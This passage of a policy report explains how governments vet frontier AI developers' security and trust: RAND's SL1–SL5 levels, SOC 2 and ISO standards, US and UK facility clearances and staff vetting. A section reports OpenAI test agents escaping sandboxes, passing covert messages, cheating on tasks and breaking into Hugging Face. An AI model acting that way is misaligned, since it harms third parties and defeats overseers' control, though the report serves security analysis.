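# Security vetting of private AI companies and trust between governments

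## What governments check in an AI company, and why other governments care

Security vetting of AI companies is how governments find out whether the private firms that build advanced artificial intelligence can protect it and should be trusted with it. Other governments often have a stake in the findings and must decide whether to believe them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the US government was directly involved in funding and developing earlier emerging technologies, whereas private companies hold the critical information about frontier AI. A government that wants to know whether the technology is secure therefore has to examine the frontier developers, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day.

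### What a frontier developer holds

Most discussion of AI security concerns model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" in its study *Securing AI Model Weights* because stealing them spares a thief the data, skilled people and large amount of computing needed to build a frontier model from nothing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To run a stolen model without its developer, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might infer from the weights themselves.

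That second requirement is hard for an individual to meet but fairly easy for a state. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, recommends running the model on clusters of 64 or more AI chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) uses this example to argue that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient for having a usable model.

Many safeguards sit in the model's weights or in parts closely tied to them, so a thief could also remove them and pass on an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The developer cannot recall a copied file.

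Training methods are a separate asset from model weights, and in some ways harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns the methods could skip years of that work. Weights fill terabytes on a server and are difficult to move out unnoticed, but a method may be short enough to explain in a conversation. Traces of it are also spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees.

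OpenAI protected its model weights and its code quite differently, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story republished by NDTV. People familiar with the company said that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, because most of the code sat in one shared repository. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers got into the shared repository in July 2026, after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts. An inspector who checked only the weights could therefore approve a company even if any competent intruder could get access to its methods.

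Competitors can copy some of a model's value without a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which needs only the answers a model gives its users.

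Developers also hold customer data and unreleased models, some of which they have held back because they think the public should not have them. When the customer is a ministry, the data may include state papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks of developers, puts the theft of weights, research and customer data in one category of risk. The same category includes unauthorised use of the company's computing power and sabotage of a highly capable system, which is easy to overlook because the model is not taken.

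### The other companies that handle it

A developer shares some of this with outsiders. Cloud providers operate the computers used to train and run models, contractors supply training data or test models before release, and some customers get early access.

Unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows why an inspector may need to check an AI company's contractors and suppliers as well as the company itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave this model, which has strong cyber capabilities, to a small group of partners that included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Within days an unauthorised group was using it. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said the group got in because one member was a contractor for Anthropic and because the group guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past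 practices, which other hackers had taken from the start-up Mercor. According to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, traced its own breach to malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used free software library. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

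If the press accounts are right, the group reached the model through a software library, then a data supplier, then a contractor's access rights, and an inspection of Anthropic's offices would have missed most of that path. The group could use the model, which is less serious than having a copy because a developer can close an account. But the case suggests that inspections should cover a network of firms. Some of those firms serve several developers. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three companies involved a single contractor.

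### Security, danger and trust

When a government announces that it has checked an AI company, it may have answered any of three different questions.

The security question is whether anyone could steal, alter or disrupt what the company holds. The danger question is what harm the model could do in the hands of someone who obtained it lawfully, or by malfunctioning. Testers can answer much of the danger question by running the model, without visiting the company's buildings. The trust question is who owns the company, whom its directors answer to, and whether any employee is working for somebody else.

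Recent prosecutions of people accused of wrongdoing while working at AI companies explain why trust has become a higher priority. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, which also describes AI companies hiring former intelligence officers to detect such activity.

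A company can do well on one question and badly on another. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, so it has no reason to guard any particular copy. RAND leaves published models out of its study for the same reason. But whether the model is dangerous remains an open question, especially since users can remove its safeguards. Another company might have a fairly harmless model but weak security. A third might pass every technical inspection but have an owner who would give the weights to a foreign intelligence service on request.

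The questions about danger, security and trust affect one another. Skilled thieves are more likely to target a more capable model, so how much security a company needs depends on how dangerous its model is. A disloyal engineer is a problem for both security and trust. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that involved both danger and security because the intruder was the developer's own system. Still, each question needs its own answer. A foreign minister who learns that a government laboratory tested a model before release knows something about what the model can do, but almost nothing about whether a spy could copy it.

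### Why a foreign government has a stake

A country with no frontier developer of its own is still at risk if a developer elsewhere loses its weights, because a third state could use the stolen model to attack any country's banks or hospitals. CSET states, without reporting an actual theft, that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt them to its own ends. The two cases RAND could point to in 2024, one clear and one arguable, were leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A victim might never notice a theft by an intelligence service, and a government might never announce one, so the short list of known cases offers little reassurance.

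Allies also worry about their own secrets. CSET wants US agencies to give AI companies intelligence about the people attacking them, though it concedes that some of it is too sensitive to share. Because governments pool intelligence, what the agencies pass on could include a partner's material. Its safety would then depend on a company that the partner has probably never inspected, and on that company's contractors. A ministry that sends its own documents to a foreign developer's model every working day faces the same risk.

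The problem is hardest when governments make promises to each other. If two rival governments agree not to train models above a certain size, each is making a promise on behalf of the companies that do the training, and those companies could secretly break it with or without their government's knowledge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have US companies notify their government of large data centres and large training runs, so that no large run happens undetected and unauthorised. Companies would also describe how they protect their model weights. These measures would help the US government know what its companies are doing, but would do little to reassure a foreign government that doubts the US government itself.

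*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers agreements that may restrict how parties use a model as well as how they train one. Monitoring use means monitoring every running copy, and one promising way to do that is to keep the model's weights at a few known sites. This works only if nobody, including insiders, can take a copy to an undeclared site, and if another party can confirm that. Weight security, which began as a company's commercial concern, therefore becomes a condition of the agreement. The paper also warns that defences good enough against the most capable states could take many years to build.

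Secrecy can also create distrust, because a government that checks a company carefully but tells nobody may look to other governments much like one that has done no checks. CSET argues that excessive government secrecy about AI risks mistrust and misunderstanding abroad. Brundage and colleagues make a related point, that a lack of verified information about competitors' capabilities can feed an arms race.

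### From a standard to a decision abroad

In an invented case, Larkfield is a frontier AI developer in the country of Astria. Astria's government wants to know whether Larkfield's model weights are safe from theft, and the government of Belmark, another country, wants to know whether it can believe what Astria tells it.

1. Standard: Astria settles what "secure" means, and against whom. Defences that would stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service.
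2. Check: Astria's officials, or an outside firm, examine Larkfield against the standard. They read records, interview staff and perhaps try to break in.
3. Result: the examiners reach a conclusion, which holds for a certain set of systems on a certain date.
4. Disclosure: Astria and Larkfield decide who may read how much of it. The public might get a paragraph and Belmark a few pages.
5. Reliance: Belmark shares a secret, buys the model or signs an agreement on the strength of what it has read, or else declines to.

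Any step can go wrong, but Belmark sees mainly the fourth, and a careless examination can end in the same short letter as a thorough one. Astria might have chosen an easy standard, the examiners might have overlooked a contractor, or Larkfield might have rebuilt its systems since the examination. Brundage and colleagues caution that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Four terms describe what goes on in the middle of this sequence, and writers use them loosely.

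- Vetting is a government's own check of a company (its owners, staff, sites and systems) before trusting it with something sensitive.
- An audit is an examination of a company against a standard by a party independent of it, with access to non-public information. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is broader and counts internal reviews as audits, so Belmark should always ask who carried one out.
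- Assurance is the confidence that a conclusion deserves, given how far the examiners looked and what Larkfield let them see. Two companies can both pass, with very different assurance behind the word.
- Verification means establishing that a party keeps its commitments without relying on its word. Brundage and colleagues apply the term more widely, to the confirming of any specific claim, such as a figure for the computing used in training.

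### Relying on an ally and relying on a rival

If Belmark and Astria are allies, Belmark can assume that Astria wants Larkfield to be secure, because the same thieves threaten both countries. Belmark's worry is that Astria's vetting may be flawed because the standard is weak, the inspector is inexperienced, or the examination is two years out of date. Belmark can resolve many of these doubts by asking how Astria vets companies, comparing the two countries' standards, or sending an observer, and it can share less if any doubts remain.

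If Belmark and Astria are rivals, Belmark has to consider that Astria and Larkfield may be deceiving it together. Astria's certificate is then worth little, because Astria is also under suspicion. Brundage and colleagues call the confidence needed here "treaty-grade verification", meaning that the conclusion holds even if the audited party takes every chance to cut corners and deceive. They think competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, though they acknowledge that states have inspected one another's missile facilities. They suggest using independent auditors as go-betweens.

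Rivalry also changes what Belmark needs to find out. An ally mostly wants to know whether outsiders can break into Larkfield, but a rival wants to know what Larkfield itself is doing, perhaps with Astria's approval, and even perfect security is no evidence about that. Astria can't give Belmark free access to check, because Larkfield's defences are partly meant to keep out Belmark's spies. A list of unrepaired weaknesses might reassure an ally that the examiners were honest, but a rival could use it to break in.

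Many pairs of governments fall somewhere in between. Belmark might be a friend of Astria and still depend on closed models that Astria could one day cut off, so it has reason to ask about Astria's intentions as well as its competence. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends preparing for that risk by keeping lawfully obtained open weights and the machines to run them.

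## The security standards a company is measured against

Astria needs a standard to check Larkfield against, and a common starting point is the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights. RAND defined each level by the attacker it should stop, then listed the defences a company would need. It collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against.

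### The five levels

- SL1 should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random. The company encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, requires a second proof of identity at login and installs most software updates within two weeks.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers who want an easy target and will put only moderate effort into this one. Weights stay on servers and off laptops, and an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the company treats the system as secure. SL2 makes no allowance for disloyal employees, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at this level.
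- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. The weights sit in a few central places, and even authorised staff work with them through software that makes copying difficult. The company screens people with access every six months. It also hires an elite outside team to attack the system, and gives that team employee credentials and the source code.
- SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading intelligence services, which can mount more than 100 of them a year. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and special chips protect the weights even while the model is running ("confidential computing"). The company also vets its investors.
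- SL5 should stop the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Except when customers are using the model, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and hardware and software come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier.

At SL3 a company can still rely on carefully reviewed software running on ordinary machines. The main change at SL4 is that RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, because a state may hold a large stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND also calls for two layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

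The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 defences would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So if Astria tells Belmark that Larkfield has reached SL4, Belmark is relying on a disputed view of which defences stop spies.

RAND also assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations operating there. Even if Larkfield met a high security level, that would therefore not show Belmark that the weights were safe from Astria's own government.

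The levels also do not cover everything a developer holds. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a parallel scale for training methods after finding 44 ways to steal them.

### What developers claim to have reached

RAND offered the security levels as guidance, and described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. No official body certifies that a company meets a level such as SL3, so little is publicly known about which levels companies meet.

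The most direct estimate comes from *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. This is one informed person's guess, and she added that nobody had stated it publicly. Developers that have begun SL4 work have not necessarily reached SL4.

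Companies' statements about their own security are hard to translate into RAND's levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect. It designed that standard to stop most attackers, but not a state that targets the company with sophisticated methods. This sounds close to SL3, but Anthropic wrote the standard and assessed its own compliance. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for models with particular abilities, but these recommendations don't show what security the company has in place.

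CSET judges that China could steal the leading American models, which is consistent with companies being below SL4. It expects that even an option to secure some weights against states could take years to develop, partly because the models have to keep serving large numbers of untrusted users. On this evidence, a foreign government could reasonably trust the leading developers to resist ordinary criminals, but not an intelligence service.

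### General security standards

Companies that sell software usually show their customers a certificate or report against a more general standard. Four of these come up often.

- SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, which NIST, the US standards agency, maintains for federal computer systems. An agency chooses a low, moderate or high set, depending on how much damage a breach would do, and an assessor checks that the controls are in place and working.
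- SOC 2 is an accountant's report on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American accountants' institute. Security is always included, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period of months.
- ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company assesses its own risks, selects controls and explains any it leaves out. A certification body then checks that the company follows its own system.
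- ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to the management of AI, including who is responsible for a system and how it could affect people. Security is a small part of it.

Passing any of these is weak evidence that a company could resist a state attacker, mainly because the company makes so many of the choices itself. Under ISO/IEC 27001, it decides which parts of the business to include and which attackers to worry about. If Larkfield decides that criminal gangs are its most serious threat, it can earn the certificate by building and documenting a good system against them. The auditor examines records and interviews staff, but does not have to attack the company as an intelligence service would. RAND noticed the same problem in flexible frameworks generally, because organisations that set their own requirements can end up with very different ideas of what is enough.

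SP 800-53 leaves the company less discretion, because its controls are written down and its high set is demanding. But even strict government standards fall far short of the measures RAND lists for SL3 and SL4. FedRAMP High, the US government's approval for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, is based on the high set of SP 800-53 and is only one item in RAND's list for SL4. SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors who handle sensitive unclassified information, is only one item in the list for SL3. RAND also cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure, and concludes that the requirements and resources available to critical infrastructure sectors do not reliably keep foreign states out.

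The certificates still have some use. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run basic security matters, because the more advanced defences depend on it. If Larkfield couldn't pass a SOC 2 examination, Belmark would have no reason to read further.

### Standards written for frontier AI

The general standards are weakest where an AI developer differs from other companies. In its lists, RAND could often cite an established document for ordinary security, but it had to write its own descriptions of several measures specific to AI. These include interfaces that let staff work with weights without copying them, limits on how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights, and ways to detect distillation. RAND thought that defences built into the model or its inputs and outputs were less reliable than most of the other measures it listed. It also recommended developing specialised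 hardware for running models at SL5, so an inspector in 2024 had no finished product to look for.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes standards for securing model weights. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs must state a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The company must also keep a register of where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt them, restrict and monitor access, run background checks on people who could reach them, and test its defences, with outside reviews where appropriate. It may use other measures if they achieve the same result.

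Every signatory must plan for roughly the same attackers as SL3 covers. It must also consider states if it expects them to attack, but the company largely decides for itself whether to expect that. If Larkfield signed the code, Belmark would learn that Larkfield had promised to protect its weights and had explained its plan to EU officials. Belmark would still need to read the security goal to find out whether the plan was meant to stop a spy agency.

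US guidance in 2025 dealt more with organisations that use AI. In May, the National Security Agency (NSA) and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems. In August, NIST proposed adapting SP 800-53 to AI, with one planned version for developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketched a government-enforced regime for developers that would draw on NIST standards "if developed". CSET wanted the NSA and CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, to take the lead in exploring the highest levels of security.

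*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), available in draft by May 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5, RAND's top security level, into requirements for AI data centres. It argues that developers need rules that fit their work, allow for productivity and can change with the technology. Examiners can check a company against such a document, but publishing it does not bring any company closer to SL5.

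### One control under each standard

The differences are easier to see with a single control. Suppose 300 of Larkfield's engineers can make a full copy of the weights, and a manager has approved each engineer's access.

| Standard | What Larkfield must do about copying | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|
| RAND SL3 | Let at most 20 people make copies, with several people, including a senior executive, approving each copy | No official test. An examiner could count the accounts and have an outside team try to make a copy with an employee's credentials |
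| SP 800-53 | Give each person only the access the job requires | An assessor reads the rules, interviews staff and tests the settings |
| SOC 2 | Follow its own controls for granting, reviewing and removing access | An accountant examines a sample of approvals and removals |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Have an access policy that fits its own assessment of the risks | A certification body checks the policy and records of its use |
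| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assign responsibility for the AI system and manage its risks | A certification body checks the management records |
| EU code | Authorise only the people and software that need access, and review the list regularly | Larkfield's account to EU officials, with outside reviews where appropriate |

Larkfield fails RAND's SL3 because it lets 300 engineers make copies and the limit is 20. It could well pass SOC 2 and both ISO standards, since it has a rule and can show that it follows it. Under SP 800-53 and the EU code, the result would depend on whether the examiner believed that all 300 engineers need to make copies. RAND's limit is open to dispute, since some of its experts insisted on cutting access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

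Counting the staff who can copy the weights directly is only part of the check, because others might still carry the weights out in pieces. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is to let researchers run their own programs on the weights but limit the output, for example to one gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts. A dishonest researcher would then need more than 80 years to take out a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that a compressed or partial copy, a tenth of the model's full size or less, may work well enough. Taking that out would require two months or less. RAND's other example, a limit on total output of less than 1 per cent of the weights a year, would prevent this. An examiner who confirmed only that Larkfield "limits output" would miss the difference between the two limits. At SL4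 the limit has to be built into hardware, so that an intruder who takes over the software can't remove it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

All these standards mainly address people who want to steal from the developer. But OpenAI's models carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring how well two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which could use tools and act on a computer without a person directing each step. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and placed the models in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. However, the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

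The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and found flaws in it that gave them access to the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

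OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.
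- On 19 July another alarm led to a fuller investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice some signals and to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, early signals could have triggered a faster response.

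Outside researchers checked part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises by two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing from their report that mattered to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised channel and had developed a way to cheat on every task within four hours. The three researchers' work supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but they did not examine the company's security.

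### When the intruder is the developer's own model

RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, and OpenAI's account of the July incident concerns servers, passwords and data, so, strictly speaking, the incident does not show that OpenAI fell below any level. But on 19 July agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research systems and access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. An examiner assessing weight security would want to know what a human thief could have reached with that access.

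Some of the usual controls, such as a limit on how fast data can leave a machine, work whether the intruder is a person or a model. SL3 already includes OpenAI's main lesson, that a company needs several independent defences because any one of them can fail.

Other controls work only on people. RAND's defences against insiders include background checks, security training and the threat of prosecution, none of which would deter a model. Even SL1's basic rule against sharing accounts is about employees. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory credential, which let them build their message board without exploiting a software flaw.

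The standards also assume that attackers work at human speed. SL3 allows a company seven days to install critical updates on production systems. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The alarm of 27 June shows how an audit that relies on records could miss a failure. The monitoring tool worked, and staff investigated and found the right cause, so an auditor sampling the case for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 might well have marked the control as effective. The failure was the decision to let the test continue, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July. According to its report, behaviour like this does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. Staff whose response plan was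 written for intruders may not apply it to their own company's experiment.

The EU code comes closest to covering the problem. It treats a model that copies itself out of the company, or sabotages the company, as a form of insider threat, and it calls for sandboxes. But OpenAI had sandboxes, and its agents were looking for test answers that belonged to someone else. A company could keep its weights from leaving, as the code intends, and still fail to stop its models from attacking a third party.

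OpenAI has since announced stricter isolation, round-the-clock monitoring of its agents' reasoning, and a rule that staff should pause an experiment if they cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

The incident also shows that examiners can overlook the systems used for testing. RAND considered five settings in which a developer must protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access and installation at a customer's site. It did not list testing separately, although a developer may run its most capable models with their safeguards off during tests. Belmark could ask whether Astria's examination of Larkfield included the test systems, and who at Larkfield has the authority to stop a test.

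## How governments clear, inspect and exclude companies

Astria needs some power over Larkfield before it can check the company against any of these standards. That power usually comes from a contract, where Larkfield accepts an inspection in return for government work. Lawmakers can also give officials the right to demand answers from companies that sell nothing to the state. Or Astria can stop buying from Larkfield and tell its other suppliers to do the same.

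### The steps of a US facility clearance

A facility clearance is a government's decision that a company may hold classified information. In the United States most companies get theirs from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a branch of the Pentagon that also acts for more than 30 other federal agencies.

1. Sponsorship: a company can't apply on its own behalf. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must confirm that the company needs classified information for a particular piece of work.
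2. Ownership: the company declares its foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and customers, and DCSA decides whether any of them could influence how it handles secrets. For a small investor with no seat on the board, a resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. A foreign parent that owns the whole business may have to hand its votes to US citizens whom the government approves, and who then run the business largely without it.
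3. Managers: the top executive, the chair of the board, the security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must each obtain a personal clearance. Other directors can go without if the board formally bars them from classified information.
4. Sites and systems: the clearance alone does not let a company keep secrets on its premises. DCSA separately approves the storage, and authorises each computer system that will process classified information, using controls from SP 800-53. The most sensitive intelligence needs a specially built room with its own accreditation.
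5. Continuing inspection: the company inspects itself every year and reports changes of ownership, suspicious approaches to its staff, and breaches. DCSA also sends its own reviewers, who give a rating from superior to unsatisfactory.
6. Loss: if the reviewers find serious problems, DCSA can suspend the company from new classified work until it fixes them, or revoke the clearance. A clearance also ends when the company no longer has classified work to justify it.

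Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, according to a 2026 ruling in the company's later dispute with the Pentagon (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*).

Ownership may be the most awkward step for a frontier developer. Training models costs so much that developers raise money around the world, including from sovereign wealth funds in the Gulf. Companies have long had to declare foreign holdings of 5 per cent or more. A smaller stake can fall below that threshold, but the company must still disclose foreign debts and any foreign right to choose directors. A developer that sells new shares every few months also has to keep its declaration up to date.

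Britain's equivalent, the Facility Security Clearance (formerly "List X"), works similarly. A company needs one to hold material classified Secret or above at its own premises. A contracting authority must sponsor the company, which must also appoint a security controller and a contact on the board.

For an AI company, the most important difference between American and British clearances is how they treat nationality. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold an American personal clearance. Britain has no general citizenship requirement, though particular jobs can have one. It relies more on how long a person has lived in the country, usually at least five years for regular access to Secret material. A laboratory in London could therefore put a foreign researcher on secret work more easily than a laboratory in San Francisco could.

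Both countries can also review the ownership of an AI company that does no secret work, but mainly when somebody buys into it. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government, which can block the deal or attach conditions. The Act does not cover deals completed before November 2020, so it does not apply to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI developer.

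### The parts of a company that a clearance does not reach

A facility clearance protects government secrets, which do not usually include the weights of a commercial model. Suppose Larkfield has 3,000 employees, of whom 80 do classified work on one locked floor. Astria's inspectors examine that floor, those 80 people, the owners and a few senior managers. The 300 engineers who can copy the weights may all work elsewhere in the company. None of them needs a clearance, and the inspectors are not required to ask whether too many people have access. The inspection may also exclude Larkfield's data centres, its commercial test systems and the contractors who supply its training data.

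Even the ownership review, which covers the whole company, protects less than it seems to, because an investor whom the board has excluded from classified matters can still ask about commercial ones.

Government approvals of cloud services have a similar gap. In June 2025 the US government authorised Anthropic's Claude for FedRAMP High workloads and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the Pentagon's cloud approvals for unclassified information. These approvals cover the security of the data that officials put into the service. For the Pentagon's own systems, Anthropic supplies a special version called Claude Gov, then has no access to it and can't see what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The Pentagon can therefore be fairly confident about the copy it runs without knowing much about how Anthropic guards the original.

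If Belmark hears that Larkfield has a facility clearance, it learns that Astria has investigated Larkfield's owners and trusts some of its managers. That helps with the question of trust, but it is poor evidence on whether a spy could copy the weights.

### Staff vetting and foreign-born researchers

Most people who could steal a commercial model do no classified work, so their employer decides how closely to vet them. A simple but drastic safeguard is to deny foreigners access to the most capable models, and a US government order had roughly that effect at Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026.

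Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June after negotiations. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of all US developers from using frontier models, but left the ban out of that month's executive order after companies objected.

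Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality (a "deemed export"). Ordinary use of an AI model seldom raises this problem, but a researcher who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons might receive controlled information in the answer. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log what staff ask internal models and what the models reply, since a record of opened files would miss information that a model generates.

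Defence contractors have for decades handled deemed exports by writing a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what. Just Security recommends such plans for AI developers and suggests section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology, as a guide to vetting employees. Under that section, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. The employer can rely on a clearance from the host country's government, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents. The section applies to foreign organisations that already have US permission to receive the technology, so an American AI developer could copy the vetting method but could not use the section as a licence.

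The amount of vetting would depend on how much harm a person's access could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run dangerous tests would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would get something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and questions about their finances.

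The main argument against a nationality ban is that it would drive away much of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That category is broad, and company figures are not public, but the proportion at the leading developers would have to be far lower for the loss to be small. A contacts test would still affect people with family in China most, because they have more travel and relationships to explain. But some of them would pass, and the test could flag a US citizen whom a nationality rule would ignore.

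It would not settle every case. Existing exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and US policy is to refuse them military technology. Just Security accepts that developers may have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information.

State law is another obstacle. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate what the investigation covers and let them request the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody should hand a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies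 government help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. That would probably make vetting more thorough, but an employee could lose access because of evidence that neither the employee nor the company has seen.

### RAND's options for checking the whole company

A RAND study by Mitch and colleagues looked at how the government could go beyond classified work. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, mainly about which defences companies found hardest and where officials could help. They also compared existing American regimes that make private organisations protect sensitive things. Their table lists eight regimes, though the text gives the number as seven. The eight cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors,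 contractors' classified information, contractors' other sensitive defence information, cloud services, health records and payment cards.

They concluded that a regime needs four elements: an overseer with authority, money and expertise; security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a means of enforcement. Where one was weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more common. The chemical regime has lacked an overseer with authority since 2023, when Congress let its legal authority lapse. Facility clearance has all four elements but covers only a small part of an AI company. A developer's voluntary security framework sets requirements but usually has little of the other three elements.

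The study then offers four options for AI developers and rates each on three measures.

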